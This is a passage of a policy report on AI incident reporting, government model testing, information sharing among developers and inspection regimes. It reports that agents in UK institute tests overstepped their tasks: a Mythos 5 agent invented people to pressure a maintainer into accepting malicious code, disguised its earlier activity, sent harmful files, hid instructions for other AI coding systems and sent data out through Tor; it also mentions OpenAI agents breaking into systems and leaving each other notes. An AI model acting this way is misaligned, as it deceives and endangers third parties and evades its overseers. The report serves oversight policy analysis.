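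The risk of prosecution may be small, because the computer fraud law requires intent and nobody seems to have told these agents to attack. Companies may still keep quiet because their lawyers fear prosecution, even if it is unlikely. There is also a good argument for letting prosecutors see some reports, because if a company knowingly let its agents keep breaking into other people's systems, the victims would have good reason to want a criminal case.

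The government could serve both purposes by separating them. Reports of near misses could go to the NIST center, which isn't a regulator, with a legal promise that it wouldn't pass them to prosecutors. That promise would need to be in a statute, because a later administration could withdraw a policy whenever it wanted the files. Reports of intrusions that affected outsiders would go to the Force and the victims, with no restriction on sharing them with prosecutors.

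### Two federal bills

Besides Markey's bill for an investigative board, two proposals in Congress would put parts of this system into law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier models, with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Congressional Research Service described it in July as a discussion draft. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. As of early December, there was no public sign that either proposal had advanced.

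The duty to notify Congress would be a useful check on political misuse. An administration would find it harder to publicize one company's incidents and keep quiet about another's if committee members from both parties had seen the notices. But only a serious incident would trigger the duty, so officials wouldn't have to tell Congress when they held back a model before anything had gone wrong, as they did twice in June.

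## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement, and warnings between governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the most capable American models before release, although it has no legal right to see them. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It studies whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes such as fraud, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models.

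The institute can't demand documents, fine a company or delay a release. Its work depends on companies choosing to give it their models and, as became clear in September 2026, on the White House.

### Access by agreement

Major developers have signed voluntary agreements to let the institute test their models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called this access "really, really unique" in August and said that Britain shared it only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The institute has no legal powers, but so far it has done more visible testing than the European Commission, which has a legal right to test models. The institute tested seven models in one exercise in July, while the Commission had announced no evaluation by early December.

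The institute also has more access to models than paying customers do. Developers normally release models with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. As a trusted partner, the institute can switch these off to test what the model can do without them, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Much of its cybersecurity testing uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without help.

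The institute passes on what it learns to developers, but no law sets a deadline for this or requires a developer to respond. If it told Heron's makers about the password searches and they released the model anyway, it could warn ministers or the public, but neither it nor ministers could stop the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the same criticism, noting that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about a model's safety.

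Unlike the American center, the institute publishes some of its findings. Its research on "cheating", for example, covers models that go outside a task or break its explicit rules. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the institute found that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. But testing before release gives the institute little information about how developers train their models or use them internally.

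### A month without some of the models

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners only, without the institute testing it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and cites the Financial Times' report that similar American organizations did get access. The institute later wrote in a letter that no organization outside the United States had the model. Anthropic didn't publicly explain why. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, although the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

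Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on September 25 that the institute might lose access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump's administration had asked the companies to withhold their models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

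Britain had no legal remedy against the companies or the White House, so it negotiated. On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He credited conversations with the Americans, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

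### The July tests

The institute's most important finding of the summer came from a test that went wrong. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, its staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. They had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the models open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it.

Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about one in five of the institute's 43 runs with it, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found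 and used.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and hid instructions where they expected other AI coding systems to read them.

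The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring alerted its security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. By then the agents had been active for up to three days, because nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

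The institute told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had published an account by August 5, when *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) discussed it. The public therefore learned of the incident within eight days of its discovery, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

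The institute gives several reasons for what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the exercise to solve it. ExploitGym's impossible tasks seem to have had a similar effect on OpenAI's agents. But some of the institute's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to manipulate people, because the institute hadn't thought that a model trained to behave well would need that instruction.

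### What the tests revealed and whom they endangered

The institute had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people like this. According to Scientific American, it called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which was an attack on computers. A government that had relied on incident reports and written its rules around the break-in would have looked for stolen credentials, but probably not for invented people.

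The institute detected the activity partly by luck. It was not testing for deception, and it noticed the agent because the agent used Tor. If the agent had avoided Tor, the institute might have found the activity much later. The institute can't say how likely the behavior is outside a test, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

The same tests put strangers at risk. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and the agent that approached him was more dangerous than anything a member of the public could have used, because the institute had removed its filters. The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The institute had decided with earlier models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and concedes that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. If a well-funded body that specializes in these dangers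 can miss such a public warning, requiring developers to share warnings won't be enough by itself.

The institute is now restricting internet access on its cyber ranges and building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It is also checking that its exercises can be solved and searching its past evaluations for similar behavior. These changes are sensible, but so far the institute has mostly judged its own work. It plans an independent review by METR, which also studied the Hugging Face attack, and the two are negotiating the scope. A public body should be willing to let its reviewers examine whether its safeguards worked, a question that OpenAI's outside investigators had to leave out.

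### The argument over legal powers

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that in September the government had no bill on frontier AI and had rejected an emergency "kill switch". Ministers point out that British rules already apply to AI at the point of use, as one told the Commons in May in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. Narayan had said in August that he would look at compulsory testing before release if it seemed useful, but didn't want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism".

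On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask which reporting requirements covered events like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The House of Commons published her letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee objects that laws applying at the point of use make a system's users responsible instead of its designers. Regulators can't test a system before release or block its release, and the institute has no statutory power to do either. The committee wants prior approval for systems with a high risk of violating human rights, and lighter rules for the rest.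 The government had two months to respond, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

On October 12, Narayan announced government amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. He said they would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute will also help develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. But ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the government is still considering the reporting rules. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, complained that the plans contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to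 victims, such as the operators of essential services. The unfinished American rule on cyber incidents has the same weakness.

On November 18 the Commons business committee proposed the most detailed alternative. It wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, and delay or ban a release. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

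| Arrangement | Access before release | Incident reports from developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute today | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| Government plans, October | Voluntary | Under consideration | No new power |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Regulator would monitor harms and risks | Through refusal of approval |
| Business committee | Required for independent evaluators | Compulsory, including near misses | Pause, delay, prohibit or suspend |

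The best argument against giving the institute itself such powers is that companies would show it less. A developer that gives testers a model with its filters off, and helps them get the most from it, is doing more than a court could easily compel. If the results could lead to a ban, its lawyers would tell it to hand over the minimum. Even the business committee credits voluntary cooperation for the institute's work and wants to protect it. The same problem is why American pilots' safety reports go to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator.

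This argument became weaker in September, when the institute lost access to models without having threatened anyone. Voluntary access can end for reasons unrelated to the tester's behaviour.

A British statute would not necessarily have restored Britain's access to Mythos 5.1. The most advanced models mostly come from companies in the United States and China, and if the US government forbids a company to share one, a British order can't lift that ban. Britain could bar the company from selling the model there, but that is a weak threat if the company is already withholding it from Britain. Legal powers would work better against developers that want British customers but would like to skip testing or don't report problems they find.

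The separate regulator that the business committee proposes therefore looks like the better design. The institute could keep testing by agreement while the regulator collected compulsory reports and decided what to do about them. The two would not be fully separate, because the committee also wants the institute's evidence to inform the government's limits on risk. Developers would know this, but they might accept it more readily if the law stated which findings the institute must pass to the regulator, such as an agent attacking an outsider, and which it could share only with the developer. A separate regulator could also investigate the institute when one of the institute's tests goes wrong.

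Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's ability to neutralize or get around human authorities. The government would have to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help build such a system. Monitoring would therefore begin much earlier than it does when a finished model is tested. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one has no government backing.

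### Warnings between governments

A British tester may be the first to see that a model trained in California can break into a computer in Canberra. Governments therefore have good reason to warn each other, but most of what they are known to have exchanged is test methods and results.

The British and American institutes have cooperated most closely. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and later published the results. In October 2026 the British institute was again working with the US government on the latest models. An international network of government institutes, started in November 2024, has run exercises in which members test the same model and compare results. These exercises help small institutes learn how to test and show whether two countries would reach the same verdict. But they are slow, and do little for a country whose health system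 an agent has just entered.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Rivals need one for a different reason, which is that either could mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether the US government was behind it, and US officials might not know yet. OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face case, which suggests that a quick answer could be hard to give even with a channel in place.

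Governments withhold access and information for several reasons. The Trump administration said in September that American models should be secure before partners receive them. That concern is reasonable, since every additional copy or connection gives thieves another target. But early access also has commercial and military value, which is why British officials suspected protectionism. A government may also be reluctant to reveal what its testers can detect, or to embarrass a company it regards as a national asset. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and he may see some cooperation as a step towards it.

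Most of these reasons apply much less to sharing warnings than to sharing models. Britain could tell Australia that agents had started inventing people to get code approved, and it would not have to share Mythos 5 or reveal how to repeat the attack. In August the institute gave everyone that warning by publishing its account. Publication works when a danger is general and the victims are already safe, but a government that finds an unfixed security flaw in another country's hospital system needs a private contact there who will read the message the same day.

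Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" between other nations and has proposed a single set of global principles and standards. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The business committee has asked ministers to publish their aims for the presidency within three months, including cooperation on access to models and on incident reporting.

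## Warnings shared between AI developers and with government

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor system. A misleading water-level reading made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They worked out the problem after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at about 9% of full power and suffered no damage.

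The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated the event. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the core. He wanted the company to tell plants not to cut back the emergency water too soon, but neither the company nor the regulator got that advice to other plants in time. On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency water too soon and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted.

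In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that lessons learned at one plant would reach the others. Plants tell INPO about unusual events, and its engineers pick out the ones that could happen elsewhere and send the lessons to every operator. INPO's teams also visit plants to assess how well they run and to check what each plant did about earlier lessons. Without that check, a plant can receive a warning and never act on it. INPO is a private body and works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

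AI developers have less reason to help each other than nuclear operators had in 1979. Most American electricity companies then had a local monopoly, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. But a disaster at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them, and a similar fear helped to unite the nuclear operators.

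### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

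- flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to get into a frontier model or tamper with it, including who they are and how they do it
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to act autonomously

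The Frontier Model Forum allows members to use the information they receive for nine purposes: threat detection, safer model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring systems and checks for weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a member that learned of a prompt that made a rival's model explain how to grow a pathogen could try the prompt on its own model, but couldn't use the rival's failure in a sales pitch.

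The Frontier Model Forum says its first year of information-sharing went well. According to its *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, members told each other about security flaws and exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a student or an attacker. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

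All of this comes from the Forum itself, which gives no figures. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they arrived, or how many led a developer to change a model. The Forum has to keep the warnings themselves secret, but it could publish these figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, calls the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". It also found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, systematically shares such information with other companies.

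Governments are not yet full participants either, so an oversight body can't count on hearing what the companies tell each other. When the Forum launched in July 2023, its mandate was to set up ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others. Nearly three years later it was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its ordinary ones, and that Google said it aimed to share information about serious unmitigated risks. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

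Events in July 2026 suggest the agreement has gaps even among its members. OpenAI recognized the takeover of its package server on July 5, but Anthropic, another member, searched its own test records only after the public disclosure on July 21. Either OpenAI sent no warning through the Forum, or it sent one that didn't prompt Anthropic to search.

One reason may be that the agreement's three categories mainly cover what attackers do to models and what models are able to do. OpenAI's agents were able to hack, but the surprise was that they hacked something nobody had asked them to. Heron's password searches were surprising for the same reason. A broad reading of "model autonomy" would cover both cases, but a fourth category for unexpected behavior would leave less doubt.

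### Gold Eagle and plans for a wider center

The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, the day after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. Gold Eagle is the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI developers, security companies, utilities and banks will use it to coordinate repairs and avoid scanning for the same flaws twice. The White House wouldn't name the companies involved, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source AI models.

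According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws that AI models have discovered, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. It then discloses the flaws through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University so that software makers can fix them and users can install the fixes. Participation is voluntary, and companies still have questions about liability and confidentiality.

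Gold Eagle suits a problem like the flaw in OpenAI's package server, but not a warning that agents have begun leaving each other notes. As security executive Jacob Krell says, "there's no patch to issue" when a model uses access it shouldn't have.

Krell was speaking about the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal meant to fill this gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations published the plan on August 4. Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, promptly tell any organization affected, and turn the lessons into shared tests and guidance. No single company would control the findings. SAFE would cover near misses more clearly than the Forum's agreement does, but in August it was still a draft.

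Others want a center with a broader role. Banking, electricity and other industries already have information sharing and analysis centers, which pool warnings about attacks. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators suggested that Congress consider one for AI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one under the Department of Homeland Security. Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

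For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank ways of making AI more secure. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the evaluation company involved in Anthropic's incidents, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. Those they name mostly concern testing, auditing and standards, so the conflict of interest has less bearing on the ranking for sharing.

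### One finding, from discovery to defense

The most detailed plan for a public body in the middle is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization. It covers capabilities that could cause serious harm but might also help defenders, such as skill at finding security flaws. Whoever discovers one (the "finder") reports it to a government office (the "coordinator"), which passes it to agencies and companies that can do something about it (the "defenders"). The plan draws on interviews with 66 experts and includes an invented case:

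1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its new model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator. Under the plan, a report identifies the model and gives the test results and safeguards, but leaves out the training methods.
3. The coordinator sends the report to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats.
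4. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its release.
5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure so that the owners can repair them.
6. A year later, a hostile country has a model that is about as good, but its attacks have little effect.

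The plan gives defenders time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. If someone steals the model during the second step, defenders and attackers start at the same time. The case assumes a year's head start, which looks generous given how fast the field moves. It also assumes the agency has enough skilled staff to check the developer's result.

The plan estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, at $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most of the early reports would come from five to ten companies. The plan recommends this narrow office over a center for all AI risks, on the grounds that the wider center would receive so many reports that urgent ones would wait.

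A finding about a model's hacking skill is easy to route because CISA already deals with hacking. A finding about a dangerous virus would go to the Department of Health and Human Services. But the plan identified no obvious agency for models that escape control, and assigned them to a team inside the coordinator. The case of OpenAI's agents and their notes would have gone to that team, so it would need to be among the strongest in the office, with engineers who can read an agent's logs. Several of the experts also wanted continuous monitoring, because a danger that grows in small steps may never produce a single result alarming enough to report. OpenAI's agents, for example, probed forbidden systems more often as training went on.

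### Which details go to whom

Developers may be willing to tell a government things they would never tell a competitor. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, therefore divide the information by recipient. (Three of the ten authors worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, so they know the developers' concerns and may share some of them.)

| Information | Recipients |
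|---|---|
| Training data, methods and hardware, upcoming training runs, expected uses | Government |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Safeguards, security standards, internal risk management | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

Kolt and colleagues also propose reciprocity, meaning that a developer receives warnings only if it contributes information of its own, which gives companies a reason to join. Each company could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as it kept reporting in good faith.

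Sharing only with developers that share in return makes sense for detailed research, such as a better way to test for deception, but not for urgent warnings. A developer that refuses to share may also be careless about safety, and its customers would suffer if nobody told it about a dangerous flaw. An oversight body could send basic warnings to every developer and keep the technical detail for those that contribute.

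Dividing information by recipient is also difficult where a safeguard depends on how a company trains its models. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but don't draw a precise line. A hard case arose over the summer, when OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone. Other developers badly need to know that, but it also reveals how a competitor trains its models. OpenAI eventually published the general point without disclosing its methods, so a useful middle level of detail exists.

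### Patterns across companies

A body that hears from every developer can notice things that no single developer could. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, uses this idea to design a two-layer warning system modeled on the rules regulators introduced after the 2008 banking crisis. The system covers models that developers use internally, which other rules mostly miss.

The first layer uses the same chain of finders, coordinator and defenders. The coordinator would also look for problems that recur across developers, such as one kind of jailbreak working at two companies within the same reporting period. It would track what developers share, including cloud providers, test suites and software tools, because a fault in any of these could affect them all at once.

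A coordinator that knew of the escapes at both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had good reason to ask every developer to check its test environments. But in early July it could have heard only from OpenAI, because Anthropic hadn't yet found its cases. A coordinator may therefore have to request these checks after a single early report.

The second layer uses three scores to decide how strict a company's safeguards must be. The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

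Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's freedom to act relative to that of the most autonomous system in the industry, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the model's reach into other systems relative to that of the most widely deployed model, on the same scale. Suppose Heron took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and has half the autonomy of the leading system and a tenth of the reach. Its score is 2 × 10²⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1, or 10²⁵.

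A sealed test environment brings R, and therefore the whole score, close to zero. OpenAI's agents would have been rated almost harmless just before they broke out. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum R for highly capable models and recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes. The minimum would have to be substantial, because people won't recalculate the score while they believe the model is still sealed in.

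The second score adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers with deep access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. The third score measures how consistently the model follows its rules under pressure, for example by refusing dangerous requests and using its tools with restraint. Little testing or inconsistent behavior would lead to stricter controls, such as more audits, less access to tools or a slower release.

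Mehta concedes that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance, and nobody has tested the system. The first layer doesn't depend on the scores, so a government could start with that layer and use real reports to learn whether such scores predict anything.

### The costs of sharing and some remedies

Competitors that exchange sensitive information can break antitrust law. If two developers tell each other what their unreleased models can't yet do, each learns that it has time to spare and may delay a product or spend less on improving it. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing cyber threat information would not usually raise antitrust problems. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests similar clarification for AI, but warns that a model's capabilities are more commercially sensitive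 than an attacker's IP address. A public coordinator helps because developers can report to it instead of to each other. The clarification should also address whether developers that receive the same warning may agree to delay their releases, because an agreement of this kind, even if made for safety, is especially hard to tell from collusion.

The plan also recommends copying the legal protections that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share threat information under its terms. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), that law was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, when a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Companies will be slower to join a new system if Congress lets the old one's protections lapse.

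Trade secrets are easier to protect, because most warnings don't have to include them. The coordinator can tell companies to leave out a model's design, training data and training techniques, and the law can exempt the information they do share from public-records requests. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing a developer's name from reports that go to its competitors, though this does little to hide the developer's identity in such a small industry.

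A central collection of findings would attract thieves. A spy who got into the coordinator's files might learn which models can break into power stations and which weaknesses the owners haven't repaired. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that the coordinator collect only what it needs to sort reports. The developer could keep the full evidence and show it to the defenders on request, and the coordinator could delete technical details once the owners had made repairs. Separate agencies could hold the files on biology and hacking, so that one break-in wouldn't expose both. Each of these measures makes it a little harder to spot patterns across reports, but short summaries should be enough for that.

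Warnings can also help attackers. Terrorists could learn which model to steal from an announcement that a certain model can design a more contagious virus. Defenders should therefore hear first, and the public only after defenders have had time to prepare. But the danger varies a lot with the subject. A warning that agents sometimes search old files for passwords would help criminals very little, and every company that uses agents would benefit from reading it. An oversight body that kept all warnings secret by default would repeat the mistake of 1978, when advice that could safely have gone to every plant stayed with the manufacturer.

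The coordinator could misuse what it learns. Mehta worries that a government might use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, force them to help its intelligence services or punish the ones it dislikes. The White House's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern more than theoretical. Mehta proposes that the law limit the use of reports to safety, penalize other uses and expire unless the legislature renews it. Mehta also proposes that a board with members from companies and civil society oversee the coordinator. A developer that trusted these protections would have one less reason to withhold a report.

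### False alarms

Even an honest and well-protected coordinator has to decide which reports deserve action. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers and researchers send it 2,000 findings in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and that its staff flag 90% of the dangerous findings and 5% of the harmless ones.

The test would wrongly flag 5% of the 1,990 harmless findings, or about 100. The defenders would receive roughly 109 alerts, about two a week, of which only 9 would be real. After a few months, an official at CISA might reasonably stop treating each one as urgent.

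Now suppose a second team independently checks every flagged finding and has the same error rates. It confirms 90% of the 9 real dangers and wrongly confirms 5% of the 100 false alarms.

| | Real dangers flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9 | About 100 | About 8% |
| After a second independent check | About 8 | About 5 | About 62% |

The defenders now get about one alert a month, and most of the alerts are real. The second team has to examine only 109 findings, so it costs much less than the first.

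The improvement depends on the two teams making different mistakes. If the second team ran the same test on the same model, or had the same AI system read the logs, it would tend to repeat the first team's errors. If it repeated half of the false alarms, about 50 would remain instead of 5. A second check should therefore use a different method, and ideally different people. For example, one team could read an agent's logs while another tried to reproduce the behavior.

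A second check also takes time and increases the number of real dangers missed, in this example from 1 of the 10 to about 2. The coordinator can limit the harm from both by matching its response to its confidence. CISA already sorts software flaws this way, with levels from "Track" to "Act", and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends something similar for AI. After the first check, the coordinator could ask a developer to preserve its logs and tell other developers what to look for, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It could wait for the second check before asking anyone to delay a release. But if a finding might help someone start a pandemic, the coordinator should probably alert the health department after the first check and accept more false alarms.

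## Inspectors inside the company: banks, nuclear plants and AI developers

A coordinator learns only what others choose to send it, however carefully it checks each warning. American nuclear and bank regulators don't depend on what companies choose to send, because they place their own inspectors inside the companies they oversee. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outsiders in, on terms the companies negotiated.

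Inspectors on site can still miss a danger, as they did at an Ohio nuclear plant before 2002, or see one and fail to get it fixed, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They are government employees who live nearby and work at the plant full time. NRC rules require the owner to give them a rent-free office and, once they have met the plant's security and radiation rules, the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

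On an ordinary day the inspectors visit the control room, attend planning meetings, and watch tests and repairs. They also read the plant's tracking system, where workers log thousands of small faults a year. The inspectors can see these faults even if no one decides they deserve a report.

An inspector can't order a reactor to shut down, but can call NRC managers who can. The NRC publishes most inspection reports, and it normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

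### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole in the reactor's lid. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a cavity about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

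The corrosion took years, and resident inspectors were at the plant throughout. They knew about some of the signs, such as the rust that kept clogging a radiation monitor's filters and the dried acid that kept building up on the air coolers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem but that its inspectors had not recognized what the information meant. The NRC had also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it had less reason to inspect it closely.

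In August 2001, after operators found dangerous cracks in nozzles at another plant, NRC headquarters asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced this decision and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting. The NRC's chairman disputed those findings.

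Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when the agency agreed to wait. FirstEnergy had misled the agency about earlier inspections, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million over its false statements. But the officials who worried about cracks and the inspectors who saw rust also failed to connect the two. An inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 could easily have made the same mistake, since agents leaving each other notes might have looked like a curiosity to anyone who didn't also know about the server.

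### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners work more secretly. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies share the job and keep teams at the largest banks all year. Examiners read loan files, risk models and board papers, and question staff.

Under the Federal Reserve's system in 2023, an examiner who found a problem wrote it up as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it was urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank's board received the finding with a deadline, and the examiners closed it only after checking that the problem was fixed. If the bank was slow, the regulator could lower its rating, negotiate a private agreement, issue a public order or impose a fine. The bank couldn't reveal findings or ratings without permission, partly because news of a weakness can make depositors withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered.

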